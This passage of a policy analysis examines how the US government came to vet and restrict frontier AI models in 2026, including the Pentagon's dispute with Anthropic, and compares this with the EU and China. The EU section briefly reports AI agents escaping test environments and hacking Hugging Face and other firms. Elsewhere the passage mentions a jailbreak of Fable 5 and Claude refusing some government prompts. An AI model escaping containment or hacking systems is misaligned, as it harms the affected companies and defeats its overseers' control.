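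In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The Commerce Department's new rule on chips in foreign data centres took effect the same day.

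Trump's statements have been a poor guide to what his government does. In May he rejected an order as a blocker, then signed it twelve days later with one significant change. Watching Lutnick and Bessent would have been a better way to predict American policy on frontier AI.

### How a voluntary scheme became compulsory in practice

A licensing system needs a standard, someone to apply it and a penalty for going ahead without permission. By July 2026 the first two existed in some form, though the standard was secret. No law punishes a developer for skipping the review, so it is less clear what the penalty would be.

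Under Lutnick's letter, Commerce can reimpose export controls if Anthropic stops cooperating on its current or future models, so the company can't treat the review as optional, whatever the order's wording. The letter is better evidence of licensing than anything OpenAI did because the condition and the penalty are in writing.

For everyone else the threat is implicit. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created a licensing regime but that "together they amount to one". It points out that OpenAI limited its launch two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market. Altman wrote that he had planned an open launch but was limiting it at the government's request, and he called the limited launch "bad news".

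The order also gives companies reasons to take part without any threat, and *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* lists several. The government helps choose the early users, so taking part can bring a company customers. The test for whether a model is covered is classified, so a developer has to ask the government. Companies may also prefer a mild review now to stricter regulation later. The article also says the framework could instead become irrelevant.

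The White House rejects this description. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that OpenAI had received a green light, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is mostly right as a statement about the law, since OpenAI had no legal duty to wait. But according to Fortune, OpenAI itself had said it received a green light from the government's leadership, so the company thought it had needed an answer.

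The Center for American Progress calls the June ban a "stark contradiction" of Section 3(c). The ban contradicted what most readers thought the clause promised, but not its text, because Commerce was using a power that Congress had given the executive branch in 2018.

Dean Ball called the order a de facto licensing regime when Trump signed it, and on 26 June he said events had proved him right. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complained that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence, and that "the administration itself does not seem to know". The second point is especially damaging because a company can adapt to a strict standard only if officials have settled what it is.

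Ball was right that approval had become necessary, but the order may not have been the cause. The export power predates the order, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 more than a month before the framework existed. A president could have got the same result without signing an order, by sending one letter to Anthropic and making a few calls to OpenAI. A later president could therefore easily revive the system even after revoking the order.

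Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called all this a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies with few published standards. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could abuse it, for example if officials secretly named the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and left out the Democratic National Committee. As a partial remedy, Tech Policy Press suggested keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a simple screen, such as the amount of computing used in training, so that developers at least know whether they are likely to face review.

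Anthropic and OpenAI wanted clearer rules and pressed officials to write down a procedure. Anthropic objected to the June ban but said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Neither company is neutral, because a large developer can afford a formal review more easily than a small one.

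### The jump in hacking ability

The timing makes Mythos the most likely trigger. The administration left model releases alone for its first 15 months, then drafted a review within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI concluded that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, although its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. If that is right, a president worried about cyberattacks would want to act about seven months earlier than if capabilities had stayed on trend.

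The government gave the same reason when it approached OpenAI. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The source was anonymous and had an interest in making the policy look consistent, but the explanation fits the fact that officials approached two rival companies within a month.

Any president would have faced this problem. In May Axios wrote that AI had crossed a threshold "that no administration" could safely ignore, and the Center for American Progress, a critic of the Trump administration, accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. Some action was likely whoever was in office, but it could have been much milder. A president could have paid for software repairs and extended the testing agreements without holding back any models.

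### The security agencies

The security agencies got much of what they might have wanted. The NSA decides which models are covered, and the director of national intelligence now runs the task force. On the day the government lifted the June ban, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

It is less clear that permanent security officials started the vetting. According to Axios, Bessent was concerned about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and Wiles was receptive to his concerns. Amazon also took its worries about Fable to Bessent. He and his allies thought Sean Cairncross, the president's cybersecurity chief, was not treating the matter urgently enough, while Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. This doesn't look much like Glennon's double government, since at least some of the pressure came from the Treasury rather than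 from permanent security officials.

Another president would also have had a Treasury secretary and nervous bankers, but it is much harder to say whether that secretary would have had Bessent's influence or used it the same way.

### Factions in the White House

The officials most opposed to regulation were losing influence as the models improved. Sacks had stepped back earlier in the year to join the council of science and technology advisers, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was due to leave by the end of June. Axios named Ryan Baasch, at the National Economic Council, as the person carrying on their work. Their departures made the order easier to issue but probably didn't cause it, because by then the remaining officials had a specific threat to deal with.

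The shelved May draft roughly shows what opponents of the order could still achieve. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks lobbied against it, delaying it by twelve days and cutting the government's early access by 60 days. Those concessions matter to an industry that replaces its best models every few months, but they concerned the review's timing and form, and it still went ahead. Sacks might have stopped it if he had still been involved day to day.

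Personal ambition may have influenced the methods. Lutnick had reportedly been out of favour for straying from the official line on television. Axios wrote that the letter to Anthropic "put him back in the game", and one senior official praised him for "fixing a problem". An official who gains standing from one dramatic letter has a reason to send another, which no theory of what states want could have predicted.

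### Public opinion

Public opinion probably mattered least in the spring. The people known to have pushed for action were officials, bankers and executives. The Center for American Progress describes growing public distrust of AI, often expressed as anger about data centres, but secretly testing models' hacking ability would not address that complaint. A government acting mainly to reassure voters would have published the framework and taken credit for it.

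Voters may have mattered more by October. Trump announced the task force a month before the midterm elections, and its list of people to consult includes consumers and religious organisations, making it much broader than a technical review needs. By then, though, the vetting had been going on for months.

### Scoring the forecasts

If the restrictions were predictable, somebody should have predicted them. Forecasters often grade predictions with the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no event it is

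score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Take the event "the US government delays or blocks the release of a frontier model by the end of 2026", which happened. Someone who had given it an 80 per cent chance would score 0.04, someone who had said 20 per cent would score 0.64, and someone who shrugged and said 50 per cent would score 0.25. The best-known forecasts came without a probability for anything like this event, so they can only receive rougher marks for whether the government would act, when, and in what form.

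In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that fear would take hold in Washington around 2026 or 2027. His main prediction, a government-led project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, was much bolder. That deadline hasn't passed. So far, the government has become more involved, as he expected, but it hasn't taken charge of development. In 2026 it was deciding who could use the companies' models while the companies went on building them.

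*Soft Nationalization*, from August 2024, came closest to predicting the form of government control. It expected the government to use many separate levers over privately owned companies rather than a single takeover, and by the summer of 2026 the government was using purchasing rules, export controls and testing agreements in roughly that way. The paper gave no firm date, so it can't be credited with predicting the timing. Its word "gradually" also does not fit well with a letter that took two models off the market on a Friday evening.

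*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. They offered it as one plausible path, so not every detail should be judged as a forecast. In early 2027, OpenBrain keeps a dangerous new model from the public, and officials take most interest in its hacking ability. Anthropic did much the same with Mythos in April 2026, about nine months sooner. The fictional president considers nationalising the company but instead tightens the security terms in its defence contract. The real government acted earlier and went further, by restricting public release. *AI 2027* correctly predicted what would alarm officials but did not predict these restrictions.

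People who expected deregulation to continue mostly took the administration at its word, and they had good reason to. A few weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a Paris speech and argued that the countries that built AI would come out ahead, as Axios recalled. From January 2025, the government restricted no model release for almost 17 months. Anyone who predicted each month that there would be no restrictions would have been right nearly every time, but would have missed the important change in 2026. Those who expected deregulation were also partly right about the form policy would take, since the government imposed the 2026 restrictions without a new statute or a published rule.

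| Forecast | Whether | When | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Right that the government would step in | Alarm came on time. The government project isn't due yet | Wrong so far |
| *Soft Nationalization*, August 2024 | Right | No firm date | Mostly right, though less gradual |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Right | Several months too late | Right about hacking, wrong about the instrument |
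| Continued deregulation, from January 2025 | Wrong | Held for almost 17 months | Right that no statute would come first |

These marks overstate how well the forecasters who expected government action did, because many predictions were published in the same years, some were bound to look good, and people remember the ones that came true. All three also predicted that the government would get involved, which was likely to come true given enough time. Still, two of them were written before the 2024 election was decided, and both got the direction right under a president who had promised the opposite. That is decent evidence for the weak claim. The strong claim is poorly supported, because none of the four predicted the instrument that Commerce used in June.

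Even forecasts made only days ahead disagreed about what the order would do. On the day Trump signed it, Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned that it could give officials more ways to control AI development, according to Lennett. Two days later, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that the order "slams the door" on an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, though it also noted that the order laid the groundwork for one. Formally, there is still no such agency, but eight days after the article appeared, Anthropic needed the government's permission to put its best model back on sale.

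## Would another administration have treated Anthropic the same way?

In June 2026 the government held back both Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models, but it forced only Anthropic's off the market. Anthropic was also the only one of the two already fighting the Pentagon in court. If officials treated Anthropic worse than a rival in a similar position, that supports the leadership explanation. The Pentagon dispute is the easier case to judge because the lawsuits made private emails and memos public.

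### How the Pentagon dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024. The terms for military use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model would pick and attack targets without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin found in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

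That autumn, officials who wanted Claude on a new military platform told Anthropic to drop its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with information about Americans. The surveillance limit was arguably more provocative, because Anthropic was refusing to help with things that might be legal.

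On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. The demand therefore applied to Anthropic's rivals too, although the talks with Anthropic were already under way when he issued it.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Even Hegseth had not decided which measure to use three days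 before the government acted, which counts against the strong claim.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic, which he called a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work within a day, reportedly with similar limits.

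### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Grogan argues that the dispute was over a supplier having any discretion at all, whatever the terms. Hegseth's remark about a veto supports this view, but OpenAI's contract counts against it, because the Pentagon seems to have accepted limits from OpenAI a day after it punished Anthropic for them.

Grogan could still be right if OpenAI's limits only repeated existing law, since the government would then have kept the final say. Amodei apparently thought OpenAI had won very little, calling its safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. If he was correct, the Pentagon had not given OpenAI what it refused Anthropic, and the two companies were not really comparable. So Amodei's criticism of OpenAI helps the government's case. Wiblin argues instead that the government accepted from OpenAI the same conditions for ending the contract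 that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic.

Palmer Luckey sided with the Pentagon on democratic grounds. He argued that even a harmless-looking term such as "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and that Anthropic's terms would give a company a say in those decisions.

Wiblin grants that this is a reasonable ground to end the contract and find an easier supplier. But he objects that Luckey confuses letting the government decide its own actions with letting it decide what everyone else must do. He adds that Anthropic could not have cut the military off suddenly under its existing contract, and that a careful defence secretary might welcome limits that would also bind a less scrupulous successor. He cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies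 restricting military use of AI as to say the military should use it however it wants.

Luckey's principle also gives little reason to predict that any government would have done the same. If elected leaders should decide, the outcome depends on whom voters elect, and another defence secretary could have accepted the two limits.

To test the government's motives, Wiblin considered what officials would do if they had really concluded that AI companies were building something like private nuclear weapons. He would expect them to regulate the whole industry, stop designs leaking to China, ask Congress for new laws and keep AI researchers on their side. He would not expect them to give OpenAI and xAI looser contracts, because a friendly contract doesn't make a company less powerful. In March 2026, he said, the government was doing none of what he would expect, and was punishing one company over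 a contract.

The test works well against the idea that a general fear of private power drove the Pentagon, but less well against Ben Thompson's version, in which a state turns first on the company that claims a say over its army. Some of what Wiblin expected has since happened. By August the White House was reviewing models from all the large developers. But officials started those reviews because they feared hacking, and Congress had still passed no law on frontier models.

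### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws. Congress requires challenges under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic took its other claims to a trial court in San Francisco. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" the technology, while the other law, a military statute called Section 3252, applies only to "an adversary".

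| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors | Anthropic |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act, but agreed to hear the case quickly | Pentagon |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Found that all three actions were unlawful retaliation for speech | Anthropic |
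| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act by two votes to one | Pentagon |

In April the appeals judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, many times the value of the Pentagon contract.

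At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the Pentagon chose the designation over milder measures because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer answered that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude instead. Hegseth's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months also weakens the claim of urgency.

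Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, were sympathetic to the government at that hearing. They formed the majority in September, and Karen Henderson dissented. Joe Biden appointed Lin, the San Francisco judge. The judges' politics may explain part of the split, but Henderson was also appointed by a Republican, George H. W. Bush.

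Because the laws differ, the courts could disagree about the designation without formally contradicting each other. Lin held that an American supplier who argues openly about contract terms is not an "adversary" plotting sabotage, but the 2018 Act doesn't use the word "adversary". Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain but don't let the government extend the ban to every agency or to contractors' unrelated business.

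The litigation isn't over. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, especially since Morse chose them because they ended in reversal.

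The September ruling supports Thompson's forecast, which the March injunction had weakened. By the end of the year, Anthropic had won in one court and lost in the other.

### Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for speaking out?

In American retaliation cases, if a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for an official action, the government must prove that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have. This test is about what the same officials would have done without the speech, so it doesn't test the claim about predictability, which is that different officials would have acted the same way in the same dispute. Still, if a court decides why these officials acted, it will be easier to guess what others would have done.

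Judge Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that the Pentagon had failed the test, relying partly on timing. Trump and Hegseth announced the measures one day after Amodei's public refusal. Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, finished the only written analysis of the supposed risk, a four-page memo, three days after the announcement. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

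The officials' later conduct also made their fears hard to believe, because people who thought a company might sabotage its software would not normally install more of it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the NSA and NASA reportedly began using Mythos.

Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't reach a model once it is running on military systems, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version first. The government offered nothing to contradict this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That concession means the Pentagon had no technical reason to treat Anthropic differently from OpenAI.

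The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in silence. It also said that officials who wanted to punish speech would not have kept negotiating. Lin replied that officials seemed to be making an example of the company in public while working towards a deal in private.

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about motive. Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it rejected an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. He thought the Pentagon had reason to doubt that Claude would work as needed. He noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that there had been a dispute about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude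 in an overseas operation.

The incidents look less serious in Lin's account. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned one use of Claude while talking to a contractor, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

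The announcements support both judges' views. Trump complained about left-wing "nut jobs", but also about Anthropic trying to make the military obey its terms of service. Lin took the accusation that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the Pentagon to mean public pressure, though it could equally mean hard bargaining.

The breadth of the measures is better evidence that officials wanted to punish the company. A worry about whether Claude will work on a battlefield is no reason for the federal housing finance regulator to stop using it, or to forbid an aircraft manufacturer from using it in its civilian business. The government admitted that no statute authorised that last part of Hegseth's order. Officials may have been punishing Anthropic's refusal rather than its criticism. That distinction matters a lot under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, but less for prediction, because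 in either case they went much further than changing suppliers required.

### Why did the government ban Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

The June ban is harder to judge because the government never published its letter. Reports gave three possible reasons: a jailbreak, Anthropic's sharing of its technology with a South Korean company, and the feud that had begun in February.

By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It added that testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak,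 which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

A company whose product the government has just banned has every reason to play down the problem. But CyberScoop independently reported much the same thing about older and Chinese models. If both are right, the government treated similar cases differently by leaving rival products with similar abilities on the market.

The government's best answer would be that someone who jailbreaks a model to fix minor flaws might later do so for something much worse, and that Fable ran on the same underlying system as Mythos. But this argument applies to every developer. Anthropic wrote that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, and that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though Axios had reported in May that it matched Mythos.

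The South Korean explanation better fits an order that named only foreign nationals, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. A worry about foreign access would also explain why the government restored Mythos to American companies and agencies first. But the known conditions for lifting the ban dealt with security flaws, malicious use and future models, and Fable was on sale worldwide again within three weeks. Perhaps officials were worried about jailbreaks and used export controls as the quickest legal tool they had.

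The evidence that the feud explains Anthropic's treatment is mostly circumstantial. Anthropic received two unprecedented orders in less than four months, the second while the government was still fighting it in court over the first. Michael said that export controls could keep AI labs in line. He said this well after the ban, and he doesn't work at the Commerce Department, but his remark shows that at least one official from the February dispute thought of export controls as a way to discipline companies.

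Some evidence also suggests that the ban was not simply revenge. The warning about Fable came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which did not want to see the company ruined. The warning went to Scott Bessent, whose April meeting with Amodei had gone well. The Commerce Department lifted the ban after 18 days, which would be surprising if the goal were revenge.

The feud could have affected the outcome even if nobody wanted revenge. White House officials had reportedly asked Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and he resisted. If the two sides had trusted each other more, the officials might have accepted his explanation that the jailbreak was minor, or he might have agreed to pause for a week. After February neither side had much reason to trust the other, so a technical disagreement was more likely to end in an order.

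### How did the government treat OpenAI?

The limits on GPT-5.6 are strong evidence against the simplest version of the retaliation theory, that officials restrict only Anthropic. Officials were willing to delay OpenAI over its model's hacking ability, even though they were on much better terms with the company.

The government still treated the two companies very differently. OpenAI received a request after weeks of discussion and could answer officials' questions during the tests, while Anthropic received an unexplained order and had to switch off models that were already in use. Part of the difference is that OpenAI's model had not yet launched, and delaying a launch is easier than recalling a model. But the GPT-5.6 request came after the Anthropic order, so officials may also have wanted to look consistent, or may have learned from their mistakes with Anthropic.

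| | The company cooperated | The company refused |
|---|---|---|
| On good terms with the administration | OpenAI won a Pentagon contract in February and accepted a 13-day limited release in June | No clear case |
| In a feud with the administration | Anthropic got its models back on sale after accepting written conditions | The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February, and Commerce banned its models in June |

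Cooperation seems to have mattered a great deal, because Anthropic's treatment improved once it accepted the government's conditions, even though the Pentagon kept fighting it in court. This is consistent with the government punishing defiance. But nobody can tell how much politics also contributed, because no company on good terms with the administration has yet refused a similar demand. If one does and officials treat it leniently, the case that Anthropic's treatment depended on who was in office will be much stronger.

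### The benefit of the doubt

The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos, but thinks the government's secrecy and record of retaliation leave "little reason to give it the benefit of the doubt". It cites the Pentagon dispute, officials' attempts to punish critics, and Trump's order against "woke AI".

The concession is more informative than the criticism because a liberal think tank has little reason to make excuses for Trump. The think tank also wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, as long as they disclose what they are doing and courts can review it. Trump's critics therefore disagree with him more about how the government should use this power than about whether it should have it.

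Distrust of the government is a sensible reason to demand evidence, but it doesn't establish what happened in June, because a government with a bad record can still respond to a real danger. If the Commerce Department published its letter and the jailbreak report, independent experts could judge whether Fable differed from the models that stayed on sale. Until then, the secrecy shields the decision from scrutiny, whether it was good or bad.

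EFF's *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) calls the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional. EFF filed a brief supporting Anthropic in San Francisco, where Lin later found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment. The constitutional objection has so far succeeded only in that court, as the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar claim. It is also much easier to make against the Pentagon, whose leaders announced their reasons on social media, than against a secret letter that cites national security.

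If the September ruling stands, future presidents will find it easier to exclude a domestic supplier that refuses a contract term, and a measure that looked peculiar to this administration in February could become routine under the next one. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

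### What would other presidents have done?

Biden's record offers some direct evidence of how a Democratic administration would have treated Anthropic. His Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 and accepted both of Anthropic's limits. In October of that year, his White House also issued its own list of forbidden uses of AI in national security, so Kamala Harris would have had less reason to object to a supplier that wanted limits too. But Trump's Pentagon also accepted Anthropic's limits for most of 2025, and nobody knows how long Harris's would have done so once the models became more useful in war.

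The briefs filed in the D.C. Circuit are another clue. Fifteen supported Anthropic and one supported the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included Leon Panetta, who was defence secretary under Barack Obama, as well as former secretaries of the armed services and retired senior officers. They had done similar jobs and did not think the job required treating Anthropic this way, although former officials can hold to principles that they might have dropped in office.

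Another Republican president with no quarrel with Anthropic might well have demanded "all lawful uses" and dropped the company when it refused. Wiblin says most people would have accepted that. Such a president seems much less likely to have barred Anthropic from every agency and told contractors to shun it. A general demand for control over military AI therefore looks fairly predictable, but the punishment seems specific to Trump and Hegseth.

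The June ban is closer to what other presidents might have done. Any president could have received Amazon's warning, and most would probably have asked Anthropic to do something about it. Whether they would then have sent an export control letter would have depended on Amodei's response, and he might have been more willing to withdraw Fable for a president who hadn't threatened him with "major civil and criminal consequences" in February.

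### Were Biden's rules better for the industry?

Some people in the industry came to think that one-off orders were worse than the Biden rules they had fought. That is a little embarrassing for investors who had welcomed Trump's promise to remove those rules. In March the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mocked supporters of AI regulation, writing that everyone who had favoured government control of AI was now against it. By the summer one could have said the reverse about some opponents of regulation, who had objected to filing reports and now had a government that decided when models could go on sale.

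According to the Center for American Progress, Biden's 2023 order contained only two main kinds of regulation, one for AI developers and one for cloud companies, and both were small compared with Trump's programme. Under Biden's order, a developer could tell from its own computing records whether it had to report a model, whereas other developers had to guess what had triggered the June letter.

Trade associations had made a similar complaint about the Pentagon. They told the San Francisco court that their members had lost contracts and had "no clear guidance" on products made with the help of Anthropic's technology. Their members also feared that the government could treat them as it had treated Anthropic, without any findings or process. This uncertainty harms even companies that never receive an order, because they can't tell what would lead to one.

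The comparison makes Biden's restrictions look somewhat lighter than they were. His reporting duty was light, but his rule on worldwide chip exports was not. In 2025 most AI companies were freer under Trump than they had been a year earlier. Even in 2026 a developer with no frontier model and no Pentagon contract faced few new federal duties. Biden's rules placed a modest burden on many companies, while Trump's orders placed a very heavy one on Anthropic and a lighter one on OpenAI, and any company targeted next would have little warning.

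## Do other governments and legislatures respond in the same way?

If frontier models cause governments to restrict them, governments with very different leaders should do so at about the same time. Comparing Washington with Brussels, Beijing and London in 2026 tests this, because the technology is roughly the same in each place while the leaders differ.

It is only roughly constant, because governments don't all face the same models. When the US government acted against Anthropic in June, the company's models went offline in Europe too, so European governments had no decision left to make about them. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, and China's own models are less dangerous. American and British government testers rated the hacking ability of recent top Chinese models as well behind, according to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

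Governments that share a fear can act differently. On 22 June, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would dramatically speed up cyber threats within months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Only the United States held back a model, and it was also the only member with several frontier developers under its control.

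### The European Union

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of Biden's reporting threshold, the developer must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties. It can test a model, fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and order the model off the European market. Developers don't need approval before releasing a model, so the Commission can stop one only after finding something wrong.

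The Commission's first targets are likely to be American. By mid-October its AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the AI Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such cases, and that some argue its research exemption covers testing.

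The EU set the August 2026 date for the Commission's new powers in a law it passed two years earlier, so the powers were not a response to the models that alarmed Trump's officials, although both came that summer. The Commission had proposed the law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to protect safety and fundamental rights, and legislators added the rules on general-purpose models later.

In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models, partly to protect European start-ups, but the rules passed in a milder form. After that, no single leader could revoke them alone, the way Trump revoked Biden's order. The investigations are better evidence for the structural explanation than the Act is, because they respond to what the models did in 2026.

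### China

China has no single AI law, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains. Its main rules for chatbots and similar services took effect on 15 August 2023. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities, which in practice amounts to getting a licence to launch inside China. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had done so, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

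China's first restriction mainly aims to control content, and its rules require services to uphold "core socialist values". China imposed it when its own models were well behind GPT-4, so hacking ability can't have been the trigger. The timing depended heavily on China's political system, because a chatbot that criticises the government is a threat only to some kinds of government. This holds even if, as a supporter of the structural explanation could argue, any state protects itself against threats to its rule.

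The same government has let companies publish the weights of their best models. In July the start-up Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3 online, and Dean Ball, by then working at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed it. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains the policy mainly as a response to a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder told investors that China had only 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States. If a company publishes its weights, developers abroad can improve the model and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it. The army and the banks can also run the model offline, so no foreign supplier can cut them off.

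That last reason is close to Grogan's argument about why the US government would want open-weight models. It also fits poorly with the structural explanation, because here a state's security interests lead it to restrict less. China could stop these releases, and Webster infers that officials have so far judged the risk acceptable. He thinks hacking is more likely to change their minds than political dissent, which they can already monitor closely.

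China moved towards more control on 16 October 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce (2026) published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. Companies must already register before they transfer or license any of them abroad. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). It would also ban exports of technology for writing malicious code with AI and restrict exports of AI tools that find software flaws (Xie and Huang, *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revised Export Catalogue*, Xinhua, 2026).

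The draft has large exceptions. It exempts technology that is already public, and a company that wants to open-source a new model would get a nearly automatic licence. Foreigners could still use controlled Chinese models over the internet. Concordia AI wrote in *AI Safety in China* that this was "not the end of open weight". Within a week, according to an account linked to state television and cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

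The design of China's draft is closer to Biden's diffusion rule than to Trump's June ban. Both the draft and Biden's rule exempt published weights and use over the internet. Trump's Commerce Department formally deleted Biden's rule a month after China proposed the draft.

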